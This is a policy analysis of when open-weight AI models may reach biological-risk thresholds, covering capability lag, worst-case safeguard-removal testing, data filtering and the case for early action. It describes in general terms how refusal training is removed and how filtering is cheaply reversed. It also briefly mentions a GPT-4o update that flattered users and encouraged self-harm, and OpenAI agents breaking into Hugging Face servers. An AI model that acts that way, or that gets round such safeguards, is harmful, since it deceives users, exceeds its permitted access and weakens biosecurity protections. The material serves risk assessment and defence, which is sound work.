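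None of these figures is for biology, and AISI warns that "inferences to other capabilities cannot be drawn" from its hacking results. The closest thing to an estimate for biology comes from SaferAI's tests of GLM-5.2. According to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, which relies on a TechCrunch report, SaferAI found the model a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on both hacking and biology tasks. GLM-5.2 also refused none of the dual-use biology tasks. "A few months" is vague, and the two comparison models were already two months old when GLM-5.2 came out. If GLM-5.2 is three months behind them, the lag is about five months as Epoch or AISI would count it.

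RAND has since tested several open-weight models for biosecurity risks. Steph Guerra, who leads its work on AI and biotechnology, described their capabilities as "quite comparable" to those of leading models, without giving a lag in months. CAISI's biology results for GLM-5.2 can't establish the lag either, because CAISI measured how often the model answered sensitive questions and in how much detail, but not whether the answers were right.

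CAISI's other scores suggest that the lag depends on the kind of task. On a set of olympiad-level science problems, GLM-5.2 scored 74.5% and Claude Mythos Preview 83%, but on a test of building working software exploits, the scores were 21% and 57%. Open-weight models seem to catch up quickly on questions with short answers and slowly on long, difficult projects. If biology follows the same pattern, the lag will be shorter for the knowledge that helps a novice than for the expert work that the upper threshold covers. Four to eight months seems a reasonable working range for the lower threshold, while a forecaster should allow for a year or more for the upper one.

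### What could change the lag

The lag has changed a lot. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that open-weight models took more than a year to match GPT-4. OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem before answering, with o1-preview in September 2024. The first really capable open-weight reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1, followed only four months later.

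A large jump by closed models could lengthen the lag again. In April 2026, AISI measured some of the largest jumps in hacking ability it had ever seen, from Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5. It does not treat the four-to-seven-month lag as a prediction of when open-weight models will match them. Epoch's October figure of six to seven months gives some support to that caution, because counting back from GLM-5.3's announcement in August leads to January or February, before either model came out.

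Distillation (training a model on the outputs of a stronger one) could shorten the lag because copying an ability is usually cheaper than developing it. Axios reported in *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) that researchers at the security company Graphistry suggested Z.ai had distilled GLM-5.2 from GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8. The researchers did not prove it, and Z.ai did not respond to Axios' request for comment.

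Distillation may also make the lag uneven. AISI and CAISI jointly tested Kimi K3 and found that it was the strongest open-weight model they had seen at hacking, but still far behind the leading American models on the hardest tasks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* raises distillation as a possible explanation. A distilled model can learn only from the answers a closed model gives, so a company that blocks dangerous biology answers may also be keeping them out of its imitators' training data. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

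Developers can also delay a release. In August 2026, Z.ai held back GLM-5.3's weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safeguards, because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). The delay was short compared with a lag of several months, but it shows that a leading open-weight developer will hold back a model over a dangerous capability.

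Even after the weights are published, the largest models need expensive hardware to run. Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card trail the leading models by a year or less. Someone with little money might therefore have to wait longer than the lag suggests for a smaller model, or rent computing power by the hour.

### Combining the two forecasts

A forecaster can combine the crossing date and the lag by listing every way an open-weight model could reach the threshold by a given date and adding up the probabilities. In an invented example with six-month periods, a closed model has a 0.2 chance of crossing the threshold in period 1, 0.3 in period 2, 0.2 in period 3, and 0.3 after that. An open-weight model has a 0.3 chance of following in the same period, 0.5 one period later, and 0.2 two periods later.

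An open-weight model can arrive in period 1 only if a closed model crosses at once and the lag is zero:

0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06

There are two ways for it to arrive in period 2, either an immediate crossing with a lag of one period or a crossing in period 2 with no lag:

0.2 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.19

There are three ways for it to arrive in period 3:

0.2 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.25

Together, these probabilities give a 6% chance that an open-weight model will reach the threshold by the end of period 1, 25% by the end of period 2 and 50% by the end of period 3. A government that needs 18 months to prepare would therefore have an even chance of being too late if it started today. The forecast does not determine how high the probability should be before a government starts preparing.

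The calculation assumes that the lag does not depend on when the closed model crosses the threshold. In practice, an unexpectedly early crossing may be followed by a longer lag, because it may have come from a large jump that others find hard to copy. If the lag were always two periods after a crossing in period 1, the chance that an open-weight model crosses by the end of period 2 would fall from 25% to 9%, though the chance by the end of period 3 would still be 50%. An early crossing could also be followed by a shorter lag, if it came from a published discovery that helped every developer at once.

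The example also assumes that developers publish the weights as soon as they have a capable enough model. If they all waited six months, every figure would move back by one period:

| Chance by the end of | Period 1 | Period 2 | Period 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed model crosses | 20% | 50% | 70% |
| Open-weight model, dates independent | 6% | 25% | 50% |
| Open-weight model, early crossing hard to copy | 0% | 9% | 50% |
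| Open-weight model, all developers wait six months | 0% | 6% | 25% |

Restraint by a single company achieves much less if it has competitors. Suppose only one open-weight developer could reach the threshold in the three periods, and it had a 50% chance of keeping the weights private. The chance of an open-weight model reaching the threshold by the end of period 3 would fall from 50% to 25%. With three such developers deciding independently, there would be a seven in eight chance that at least one would publish its weights, so the overall chance would fall only to about 44%.

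A forecaster should recalculate these probabilities as new information arrives. If a closed model crosses the threshold in period 1, the only remaining uncertainty is how long an open-weight model will take to follow. The chance that one does so by the end of period 2 rises from 25% to 80%, and under the example's assumptions it reaches 100% by the end of period 3.

### Whether the lower threshold is still ahead

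For the lower threshold, something like that news came in 2025, with the precautionary triggers for Claude Opus 4 in May and GPT-5 in August. Even with a lag of ten months, the longest recent one in the table, open-weight models would have matched Opus 4 by March 2026 and GPT-5 by June.

Open-weight models have kept to that schedule on general ability. Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in April 2026, scores 151.6 in the data behind Epoch AI's index, compared with 143.4 for Opus 4 and 150 for GPT-5. Its lead over GPT-5 is well within the margin of error. The index doesn't measure biology specifically, but SaferAI and RAND found nothing to suggest that biology is an exception.

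Closed models may have crossed the threshold later than 2025, when the companies added safeguards as a precaution. If they crossed it with GPT-5.5 in April 2026, the model from which OpenAI trained GPT-Rosalind-5.5, then a lag of four to eight months puts an open-weight equivalent between August and December 2026. Even this later starting date leaves hardly any time to prepare. The companies added safeguards because they doubted they could rule out that their models had crossed the threshold, and the same doubt now applies to models that anyone can download.

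For someone responsible for the lower threshold, therefore, most of the work is now measurement rather than forecasting, above all testing current open-weight models directly. Someone who thinks the threshold requires clear success in a laboratory could disagree, because Parry's forecasters expected only 11% of novices with models to succeed even in 2030. By that standard, open-weight models may be years from reaching the threshold. But waiting for laboratory proof would be risky, because nobody can recall an open-weight model once it is released.

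The upper threshold still needs a forecast of both parts. Anthropic was least certain about its decision on Mythos 5, in June 2026. If that model had crossed CB-2, a lag of four to eight months would bring an open-weight equivalent between October 2026 and February 2027. A longer lag is more likely for work this difficult, but even a one-year lag would end in June 2027, before a government that started today could pass and apply a law if doing so takes 18 months.

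## Assessing an open-weight model before release

The developer of an open-weight model can use most of the tests that closed developers use, but has to run them on a different version of the model. Closed developers can reasonably test a model with its safeguards on, because every user has to go through them. If the filters stop most dangerous requests, the developer can concentrate on what gets past. The developer can also correct mistakes after release. OpenAI updated GPT-4o in April 2025, then went back to the old version because outside testers found that the new one flattered people excessively and encouraged self-harm. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien et al., 2026) contrasts this with OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month, creating copies that OpenAI cannot take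 back.

Anyone who downloads an open-weight model decides whether to run the developer's filters alongside it. The model's training to refuse dangerous requests comes with the weights, but users can alter the weights. RAND found that removing the safeguards from the open-weight models it tested was "pretty trivial and low-cost". The developer therefore has to assess the most dangerous version that others could make. Tse and colleagues would allow an unrestricted release only if the risk is broadly acceptable for both the published model and altered versions of it. They also report evidence that removing safeguards increases dangerous capabilities more in larger models, which would make testing only the published version more misleading as models grow.

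A realistic test of the lower threshold gives a novice a model that experts have already altered. Most novices couldn't alter a large model themselves, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that many users have neither the skill nor the incentive to remove safeguards. But Tse and colleagues point out that a skilled team can do the work once and publish the result for everyone else. According to Casper and colleagues, people have already altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards.

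### OpenAI's study of gpt-oss

OpenAI published the first worst-case test of this kind when it released gpt-oss in August 2025. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) imagined an attacker who had technical expertise, specialist data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. To simulate this attacker, they used OpenAI's own training methods to train one version of gpt-oss to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology and in hacking. They did not release the altered weights.

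On long written questions about biological threats, the published model scored about zero because it refused to answer, while the version trained for biology scored above the expert baseline of roughly 20%. Testing only the published model would have shown how often it refused, but not how well it could answer. The biology-trained version was weaker at finding mistakes in laboratory protocols, where it stayed below the expert baseline even after training aimed at that skill.

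Wallace and colleagues then compared the altered gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its High threshold. They used a version of o3 that did not refuse requests, to represent what an attacker might get by evading its safeguards. The altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical knowledge and did worse on OpenAI's other biology tests. On four further tests, run with SecureBio, the two models scored about the same on average.

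Wallace and colleagues also compared gpt-oss with the open-weight models DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. The altered gpt-oss was generally the strongest, and it scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's model on SecureBio's tests. But on most of OpenAI's tests, at least one of the other models scored about as well as the published gpt-oss. They concluded that the release might add a little to the biological capability already available but would not significantly advance it. OpenAI took this into account when it decided to publish the weights.

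The test was the right kind, but the comparison with o3 is less reassuring than it sounds. By then, o3 had matched the top team of virologists in the Forecasting Research Institute's comparison. OpenAI's average over four tests doesn't establish that gpt-oss could do the same, but placing o3 "below High" was OpenAI's own judgement. Someone who thought o3 was already above that threshold would have drawn the opposite conclusion from the same scores.

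Wallace and colleagues acknowledge a different weakness in their comparison with other open-weight models. They did not give those models the same worst-case training, so they underestimated what an attacker could do with them. This probably strengthens their case that gpt-oss added little. It also means the models already in circulation were more dangerous than their scores suggested.

They may have underestimated gpt-oss as well. They had limited specialist training data and basic software tools, and they did not retrain the model on the documents that OpenAI had filtered out. An attacker also has more time than a tester. The weights published in August 2025 will still be available in 2027, when people may know better ways to draw out the model's capabilities. A worst-case estimate can therefore go out of date even if the model hasn't changed.

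The comparison models went out of date even faster. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out only after SecureBio had finished its tests, and newer open-weight models have since overtaken all three. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) tested how accurately models draw conclusions from health research. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 0.326 and OpenAI's o3-deep-research scored 0.337, a difference too small for the test to detect. The test didn't measure dangerous capability, and the open-weight models may have seen some of the material in training. Still, on this task an open-weight model has roughly caught up with a system built on o3, which was OpenAI's upper comparison for gpt-oss.

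Closed models have also improved. In *K2-Horizon* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra found 77% of the known errors in a set of mathematical papers, while GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model, found 52%. A developer who repeated OpenAI's study with today's models could still report that its new release was weaker than the best closed model and little better than the best open-weight one, even though that release would be much more capable than the model OpenAI studied.

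### How marginal risk adds up

OpenAI's reasoning about the other open-weight models is an example of the marginal-risk argument, which has four steps:

1. A developer should judge a release by the harm it adds.
2. People who want to misuse a model can already get others, and withholding the new one won't take those away.
3. Even in its most dangerous form, the new model would help them little more than the best of those they already have.
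4. The release would therefore add little harm, and its benefits can outweigh that harm.

The first step is sound when one developer is deciding about one model. The second step holds for open-weight models, but it holds for closed models only if their safeguards don't work.

The third step depends on test scores, which leave some things out. Wallace and colleagues mention that models may also differ in how easy they are to run or retrain and how often they make things up. A model that scores no higher than its rivals could still reach more people because it runs on cheaper hardware. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* adds that attackers may be able to use an open-weight model to find weaknesses in similar closed models. Releasing such a model could weaken other companies' safeguards, and a comparison of biology scores would not show this.

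In 2024, the argument was convincing for most releases. The US National Telecommunications and Information Administration concluded that year that the evidence did not yet justify restricting open weights, according to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026). The agency also recommended that the government build the capacity to monitor these models and act if their capabilities grew.

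The argument becomes dangerous when every developer uses it, because the baseline rises with each release. Imprecise tests make this hard to notice. Suppose a test can't reliably detect differences of less than five points, and each new model scores four points more than the last. Every developer can truthfully report no measurable increase, yet after five releases the best available score has risen by 20 points. Some of the confidence intervals in the gpt-oss study were several points wide. Wallace and colleagues warned that a series of releases could bring open-weight models to High or Critical without a clear jump, and they advised developers to consider absolute risk too.

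One remedy is to compare every model with the tools available in a fixed year, as OpenAI's High threshold does with 2021. The fifth developer's results would then show the 20 points. Another is to periodically review the cumulative effect of all releases so far. Tse and colleagues recommend that developers do this themselves and check whether the release threshold should move. A single developer will find this difficult, though, because much of the increase comes from other companies' models.

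Defenders of the marginal argument have a reasonable objection to a fixed baseline. Suppose a policy allows novices' success rate to rise by ten percentage points over the rate with 2021 tools. Published models have already raised it by eight points, and a new one would add three. The developer would have to withhold the new model, even though it would add no more than some earlier releases did and withholding it would not reverse the earlier eight-point rise. If a competitor published a similar model a month later, withholding the first would have achieved almost nothing. A fixed baseline also gives developers a reason to publish quickly as the limit approaches, before other releases use up the remaining allowance.

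These drawbacks are real, but they arise mostly when each company applies the limit alone. If all developers agree to the limit in advance, none of them can count on a competitor to publish first. The cumulative figure is also useful when withholding a model would achieve little, because a government can respond in other ways, such as requiring DNA synthesis companies to screen their orders. It is probably best to report both the marginal and the cumulative figure.

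Tse and colleagues recommend the most intensive testing for open-weight releases that exceed the best closed models, and lighter checks for those well below them. This saves effort, but it has a similar problem because the best closed models keep improving. Anthropic and OpenAI have treated their leading models as having crossed the lower threshold since 2025, so an open-weight model could now be a year behind them and still have crossed it. For biology, the amount of testing should depend on how close a model is to the threshold.

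### What other developers test

Most developers of open-weight models haven't followed OpenAI's example. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, RAND, 2026) reviews how developers evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between January 2025 and April 2026. It uses four criteria for "proportional evaluation", which is meant to cover risks that are specific to open-weight models and that tests designed for closed models miss. Only one family met all four criteria, and most met none.

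Casper and colleagues looked for tests of altered models and found that the technical reports for most leading open-weight models did not mention any. They knew of only one such model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported testing a version retrained for harmful purposes before release.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes worst-case assessment of open-weight models as necessary but uncommon, and says it remains unclear how to estimate a model's worst behaviour rigorously. The lack of a settled method is part of the reason these assessments are uncommon, and cost is probably another. A smaller developer may not have the training systems, biology data and outside partner that OpenAI already had.

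A missing test isn't evidence that a model is dangerous, and some of the 37 families may be too weak to cause concern. But without worst-case tests, a cumulative review has few results to combine. Outside researchers can run these tests once the weights are public, as RAND did, but by then the developer can't reverse the release. To influence the decision, they would need access to the weights before release.

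### Filtering the training data

A developer can also try to make the worst case less harmful. Removing dangerous material from the training data may prevent the model from ever acquiring the knowledge. Teaching a finished model to refuse, or to suppress what it knows, leaves much of the knowledge in place for somebody to recover.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested this on language models with 6.9 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. They trained some models on ordinary text and others on text filtered to remove material related to biological threats. The strict version of the filter removed any document containing at least two words from a list, which cut about 8% of the documents from the main phase of training. In a milder version, a small AI classifier checked the documents flagged by the word list in the last phase of training and restored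 the harmless ones. Filtering used less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

To measure what the models had learned, O'Brien and colleagues used a public multiple-choice test of biology knowledge that is related to threats but harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest of the four answers would get 46% of the questions right, so they dropped questions that other models could guess from the answers alone and added a format in which the model never sees the options side by side. In that format, the models trained on filtered data did no better than chance. Filtering did not measurably reduce their general abilities.

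Researchers then trained the filtered models further on text related to biological threats, to see how long the effect of filtering would last. Earlier safeguards had usually failed within a few hundred training steps. The filtered models resisted this training for up to 10,000 steps, covering about 300 million tokens (words or pieces of words).

Filtering does not stop a model from using dangerous information that somebody supplies. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the filtered models the relevant passage, the models answered questions about it well. This is less of a concern when the information is easy to find, because a person could have looked it up without the model, unless they need the model's help to understand it. A second safeguard, added after training, made the models worse at using supplied passages, but none of the defences in the study, alone or together, withstood every attack.

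*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that reversing the filtering in O'Brien's models would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had suitable data and knew how to use it. Filtering may therefore discourage a novice working alone, but it wouldn't stop an attacker with millions of dollars to spend, like the one OpenAI imagined.

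Researchers also disagree about why the filtered models resisted for so long. *Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) argues that missing knowledge may not fully explain it. Its experiments changed how quickly O'Brien's models recovered without removing more data or altering the models' behavior. The result applies to particular kinds of retraining, but it suggests that a model that resists one attack may not resist another.

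OpenAI had less success with filtering. It removed hazardous material from gpt-oss's training data and roughly halved several sets of biology-related data. Wallace and colleagues compared the result with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not halved, and found gpt-oss about as good at biology as they would have expected without the cut. Half of a large body of text may still be plenty for a model to learn from. Casper and colleagues conclude that how well filtering works depends on how a developer does it, and note that developers often don't publish enough detail to compare their methods. They also point out that O'Brien's filter removed many harmless documents, and that nobody knows whether larger models, which learn more from each example, need stricter filtering.

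More recent work tries to make filtering more precise or longer-lasting. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) compared removing whole documents with removing only the relevant tokens. Models trained with token removal could still recognise the filtered subject despite knowing little about it, and they learned to refuse questions about it more reliably than models trained with document removal. Because dangerous text is hard to label accurately at scale, *Beyond Data Filtering* (2025) proposes training a model so that the unwanted knowledge collects in a small part of it, which the developer deletes before release. Maiwald and colleagues note that the developer could then keep the complete model for trusted users and publish the reduced one.

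Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, combined filtering with active suppression of a subject during training. In a model with one billion parameters, recovering the knowledge took more than 20 times as much further training text as after filtering alone. They tested this on medical knowledge, and nobody yet knows whether it works as well for dangerous biology or in much larger models. If it made O'Brien's filtering 20 times as expensive to reverse, reversing it would still cost at most about $2,000.

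For now, a developer shouldn't assume that filtering a model's training data keeps the model below a threshold. The model still needs a worst-case test, and it should be able to look things up during that test, because filtering does little against information that a user supplies.

### Biological design tools

Most of the leading biological design tools with dangerous potential are already fully open, according to an inventory that Chan and colleagues cite. The tools are also smaller than leading language models, so other scientists can retrain and share them more easily. Refusal training is of little use in a model that works with sequences instead of conversation, and Maiwald and colleagues describe data filtering as the main safeguard in this field. The developers of Evo and Evo 2 left sensitive viral data out of the training sets, which for Evo 2 meant the genomes of viruses that infect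 humans, other animals and plants. The developers of ESM3-open, a protein model, left out a large set of viral proteins.

Earlier researchers had shown that further training on the excluded genomes could improve some of Evo 2's dual-use abilities. But nobody had trained an otherwise identical Evo 2 on the full data, so they couldn't tell how much the exclusion had achieved. Maiwald and colleagues avoided this problem by training pairs of protein models, one with viral proteins in its training data and one without, at sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

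Excluding the viral data worked well at first. It made the models worse at tasks involving viral proteins but barely changed their performance on other proteins. The effect was stronger in larger models. On a test of predicting the effects of mutations, filtered models improved with size only 36% as much as unfiltered models on viral proteins, but 99% as much on other proteins. A developer could therefore exclude the viral data without making the tool much less useful to most scientists.

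However, further training restored nearly all of the performance lost to the exclusion, and the computing cost no more than about $80 even for the largest model. The cost rose with model size, so exclusion may offer more protection in future tools. At present, it mainly protects against people who lack the relevant data or the skill to retrain a model, not the expert teams covered by the upper threshold. Casper and colleagues reach a similar view from the wider literature, finding that filtering works better when it covers a whole field of science than when it covers a narrow topic.

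There is also new evidence that AI agents could operate these tools for people without the expertise. In *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?*, Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) tested seven agents for RAND and found that the agents could choose suitable tools and begin to use them. The researchers recommend testing next whether agents can carry out design work. In *Restricting AI Agent Use of Biological Tools*, another RAND team, Barkan, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), looked for a way to stop agents from using the tools and found that built-in safeguards did not work against current agents.

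In the gpt-oss study, the model had a web browser, but the study did not report any tests with biological design tools. A developer releasing a model now should run its worst-case test with the design tools that anyone can already download, and repeat the test when a much better tool appears. By then the weights will be public and the developer can't undo the release, but governments and the developers of the next model can use the new result as a warning.

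## Deciding whether to act before a capability is demonstrated

A government or developer with a forecast but no test result must choose between acting on the forecast and waiting for proof. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma". Acting too early can entrench measures that don't work, while waiting for conclusive data can leave people exposed to serious harm.

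The argument for acting early has four premises:

1. An open-weight model will probably reach the threshold soon.
2. Nobody can undo its release.
3. Defences take longer to build than the warning will last.
4. Early action avoids more harm than it costs.

If all four are true, anyone who waits for a demonstration will start too late. Each premise has serious critics.

### Whether the capability is coming

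Sceptics point out that biological attacks are very rare, even though many people have the training to attempt one. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, American universities award nearly 10,000 doctorates in biological and biomedical sciences every year. Yet the deadliest biological attack in modern American history, the 2001 letter attacks, killed five people. Steph Batalis, a researcher at Georgetown University, concludes that people with the skill don't necessarily want to use it. People who do want to carry out an attack can fail at the practical work. The Aum Shinrikyo cult killed more than a dozen people with a chemical weapon in Tokyo in 1995, but might have killed hundreds if it had released the chemical as originally planned. Hong's laboratory trial also found no clear benefit from AI, so a sceptic can reasonably suspect that information was never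 the main obstacle.

Few people have the skill to carry out a biological attack, so the rarity of attacks is weaker evidence of safety than it looks. Thirty years of biology doctorates at the current rate would produce 300,000 people. Suppose that one adult in ten million would carry out a biological attack if able to. The chance of finding even one such person among the 300,000 would be only about 3%, but 250 million adults would include about 25. A peaceful record among trained biologists is therefore compatible with serious danger if a model could replace the training. Sceptics doubt that a model could do so, and that a would-be killer would choose biology over a gun.

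The laboratory trial can't settle the question, because its results were also compatible with a doubling of the success rate, and nobody can safely test a whole attack. David Relman, a Stanford microbiologist, said in *Artificial intelligence*, a September 2026 Financial Times report in The Irish Times, that scientists have not agreed on the level of risk, but that they and policymakers are "unprepared" for it.

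Experts' expectations also differ widely. Jason Hausenloy of the Center for AI Safety told the Financial Times that a large-scale biological weapons incident was possible within a year. Parry's forecasters had put the chance of a large human-caused epidemic in 2028 at 0.2%. Someone who has to decide before experts agree can ask how high the probability would have to be to justify acting.

### Releases that nobody can undo

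In July 2026, a public dispute arose over the risks of open release after Moonshot released Kimi K3, which came close to the leading American models at a fraction of the cost. Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reported that the Trump administration had considered action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese developers accused of copying American research through distillation. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported on 22 July that both companies were warning policymakers about powerful open-weight models, and noted that closed developers stand to benefit from greater scrutiny of open ones.

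Two days later, an open letter urged the government not to restrict open weights. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in Fortune that 25 companies had signed it, including Nvidia, Microsoft and Palantir. The copy Microsoft posted, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), lists more than 200 names, including OpenAI's. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", but argue that closed models aren't inherently safe either, because attackers can steal or misuse them, they can fail in ways outsiders don't notice, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure.

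This objection is strongest if closed developers make little use of their control. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) provides some evidence of how they use it, including five cases of possible biological misuse. The people involved were working scientists who had bypassed the company's regional restrictions. Anthropic does not claim that any of them intended harm.

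In one case, Anthropic's filters blocked a request for help with a grant application for research that could make a virus more dangerous. The company then found that the request came through a platform serving dozens of life scientists, some with links to military institutions. In another, a researcher spent weeks planning work on a virus with pandemic potential. The filters on stronger models confined the researcher to Anthropic's weakest models, which gave mostly clerical help. In a third, somebody used Claude Opus 5 to write an entire grant application in about an hour. The filters allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. In the last two cases, researchers used computers to design toxins, and the filters hardly interfered. Anthropic had built them to keep novices away from known weapons, not to stop experts from studying new compounds.

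These cases give some reason for concern about the upper threshold, since they show trained researchers using AI for work that could be misused. They provide little evidence about the lower threshold. Anthropic chose them because they were notable, and it says they are not evidence "of the imminence of biological threats". When it reviewed 30 days of activity linked to institutions of adversarial states, it found about 35 research efforts, most of them ordinary civilian science.

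Anthropic could investigate all five cases only because the activity took place on its own service. It could then ban the accounts and, in the platform's case, warn other developers and the authorities. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* points out that this kind of oversight is much harder when people run an open-weight model on their own hardware. Monitoring a closed model has limits too, since the platform's operator regained access within days and began using more permissive models for requests that Claude would refuse.

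Restrictions can also be hard to reverse, because a bad law may stay in force long after people have stopped believing in it. But a legislature can repeal a law, so a restriction is still easier to reverse than the publication of model weights, which nobody can recall.

### Whether defence can keep up

Microsoft and the other signatories also argue in their letter that open models help with defence. If attackers have advanced AI, defenders need models of similar ability, and openness lets many teams find and fix weaknesses. In July 2026, for example, OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help investigate because safeguards on leading closed models had misclassified its defensive work as an attack.

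The letter's argument about defence concerns cybersecurity and does not mention biology. Once somebody has written a fix for a software flaw, others can install it within days, but a vaccine needs trials and factories, and then people to deliver it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made this objection on 27 July in an Anthropic post about open-weight models. He agreed that open weights increase competition and give customers more control, but disputed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He worried that, in biology, capable models might let people weaponise pandemic-level viruses quickly with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines. Regulators authorised the first of those vaccines within a year of the virus's discovery, so "years"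 is fair only if it includes making and distributing enough doses. Even a year is longer than the likely lag between closed and open-weight models at the lower threshold.

The signatories want protections "tied to real and demonstrated harms". This can work in cybersecurity, where small attacks are frequent and people can learn from them, but in biology the first demonstrated harm might be a pandemic.

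Amodei wants mandatory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, rather than a ban on open weights. He thinks testing should establish whether open models add risk and whether attackers or defenders gain more. A test could show that a model helps attackers, but governments would have to find out separately how fast factories can make vaccine, for example by running exercises. Amodei also acknowledges that testing would have to be global to be effective, so it would need China's agreement.

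Defence might also improve without special preparation if the best closed models pull far enough ahead of open ones. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, argued this in an exchange quoted in *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a forum post from February 2026. He expected that by the time an open-weight model could help terrorists build a biological weapon, governments would have vastly more powerful systems that could find the terrorists and stop them. The post's author replied that this would require worldwide surveillance within about two years, which few leaders in AI would publicly support. Closed models also aren't far enough ahead at present for anyone to rely on this. The author still considers open models an important public good and does not support regulating them today, but would rather use the remaining time to look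 for alternatives.

The third premise therefore holds for vaccine factories and new laws, but not necessarily for a developer's own testing, which may take less time than the lag.

### Weighing the harm against the cost

The most detailed public attempt to compare harm and cost is probably *When is it important that open-weight models aren't released?*, a forum post written after Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 in 2025. The post estimates that open-weight models above the lower threshold would cause about 100,000 more deaths a year on average than if only well-guarded closed models had the capability. Most of these deaths come from a small added chance of a pandemic like COVID-19, which the post puts at somewhat more than 0.1% a year. If such a pandemic killed 30 million people, an added chance of 0.1% would give 30,000 deaths a year. To reach 100,000, the added chance would have to be about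 0.33%, or some of the pandemics would have to be worse than COVID-19.

At $1 million to $10 million per life, the damage would be $100 billion to $1 trillion a year. The author doubts that the ordinary benefits of open weights are that large, but still thinks open release at this level is probably worth the damage, because it helps outside researchers study how to keep AI under control and makes the public more aware of the dangers. The author puts the chance of an AI takeover at roughly 30%, and expects takeover and other AI risks together to kill perhaps 20% of humanity on average.

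With a population of eight billion, that is 1.6 billion expected deaths. A year of open release would break even if it reduced that toll by one part in 16,000. Nobody can measure an effect that small, so a reader can conclude that release is worthwhile or that it isn't without contradicting any evidence. One commenter also objected that safety researchers had mostly used small open-weight models and rarely used the largest. If that is right, developers could keep most of the research benefit by publishing small models and withholding the most dangerous ones.

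The author does not recommend open release, and thinks a developer would be acting aggressively if it published a model with a reasonable chance of exceeding the threshold. But the author would not campaign against such releases.

The drawbacks of precautions are easier to observe. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with safeguards that sent almost all biology questions to a less capable model, so people asking about everyday health or studying biology often got weaker answers. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reported that harmless requests had triggered the safeguards and that some sessions had stopped mid-task. On 7 August, Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) announced that a more precise filter had reduced diversions to the less capable model by about 85% in the company's own tests.

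Anthropic had expected to block many harmless requests and considered this better than delaying the whole model by weeks or months. That was probably sensible, since most users could benefit from the model at once and the company could correct the filter later. But the 85% figure doesn't measure how much useful work people lost in the meantime. After the August change, Fable 5 still blocked virology, toxicology and molecular design, so biologists couldn't use it for professional research. Some of them might be working on vaccines, so a broad block can also weaken the defences it is meant to give people time to build. In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced an access programme for biology, developed with the US government.

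### The decision rule

These disagreements are easier to sort out with a simple rule. Let C be the cost of acting early, which somebody pays whether or not the capability arrives. Let p be the chance that the capability arrives within the time preparation takes, and H the harm that an early start avoids if it does. Acting early is worthwhile when:

p × H > C, or equivalently p > C ÷ H

The harm avoided is smaller than the total harm of an attack, because even a government that starts early may not finish in time. Suppose a law takes 18 months and the capability arrives after 12. A government that starts today will leave people unprotected for six months, while one that waits for the capability to arrive will leave them unprotected for 18. H is the harm the law would prevent in the 12 months between the two finishing dates. If the capability is unlikely to arrive within 18 months, the government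 can usually put off the decision and look at the forecast again later.

Suppose, in invented units, that a measure costs 1 and would avoid harm of 20. The trigger is 1 ÷ 20, or 5%. If the measure would avoid harm of only 3, the trigger is 1 ÷ 3, or about 33%. Suppose also that both measures take a year to prepare and that the 25% chance from the earlier forecasting example applies to both. In the first case, acting avoids an expected harm of 5, which is worth the cost of 1. In the second, it avoids only 0.75, so it is better to wait.

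Someone who decides to wait should watch for news that a closed model has crossed the threshold, and plan in advance how to respond. Such a crossing would raise the 25% in that example to 80%, which is well above either trigger.

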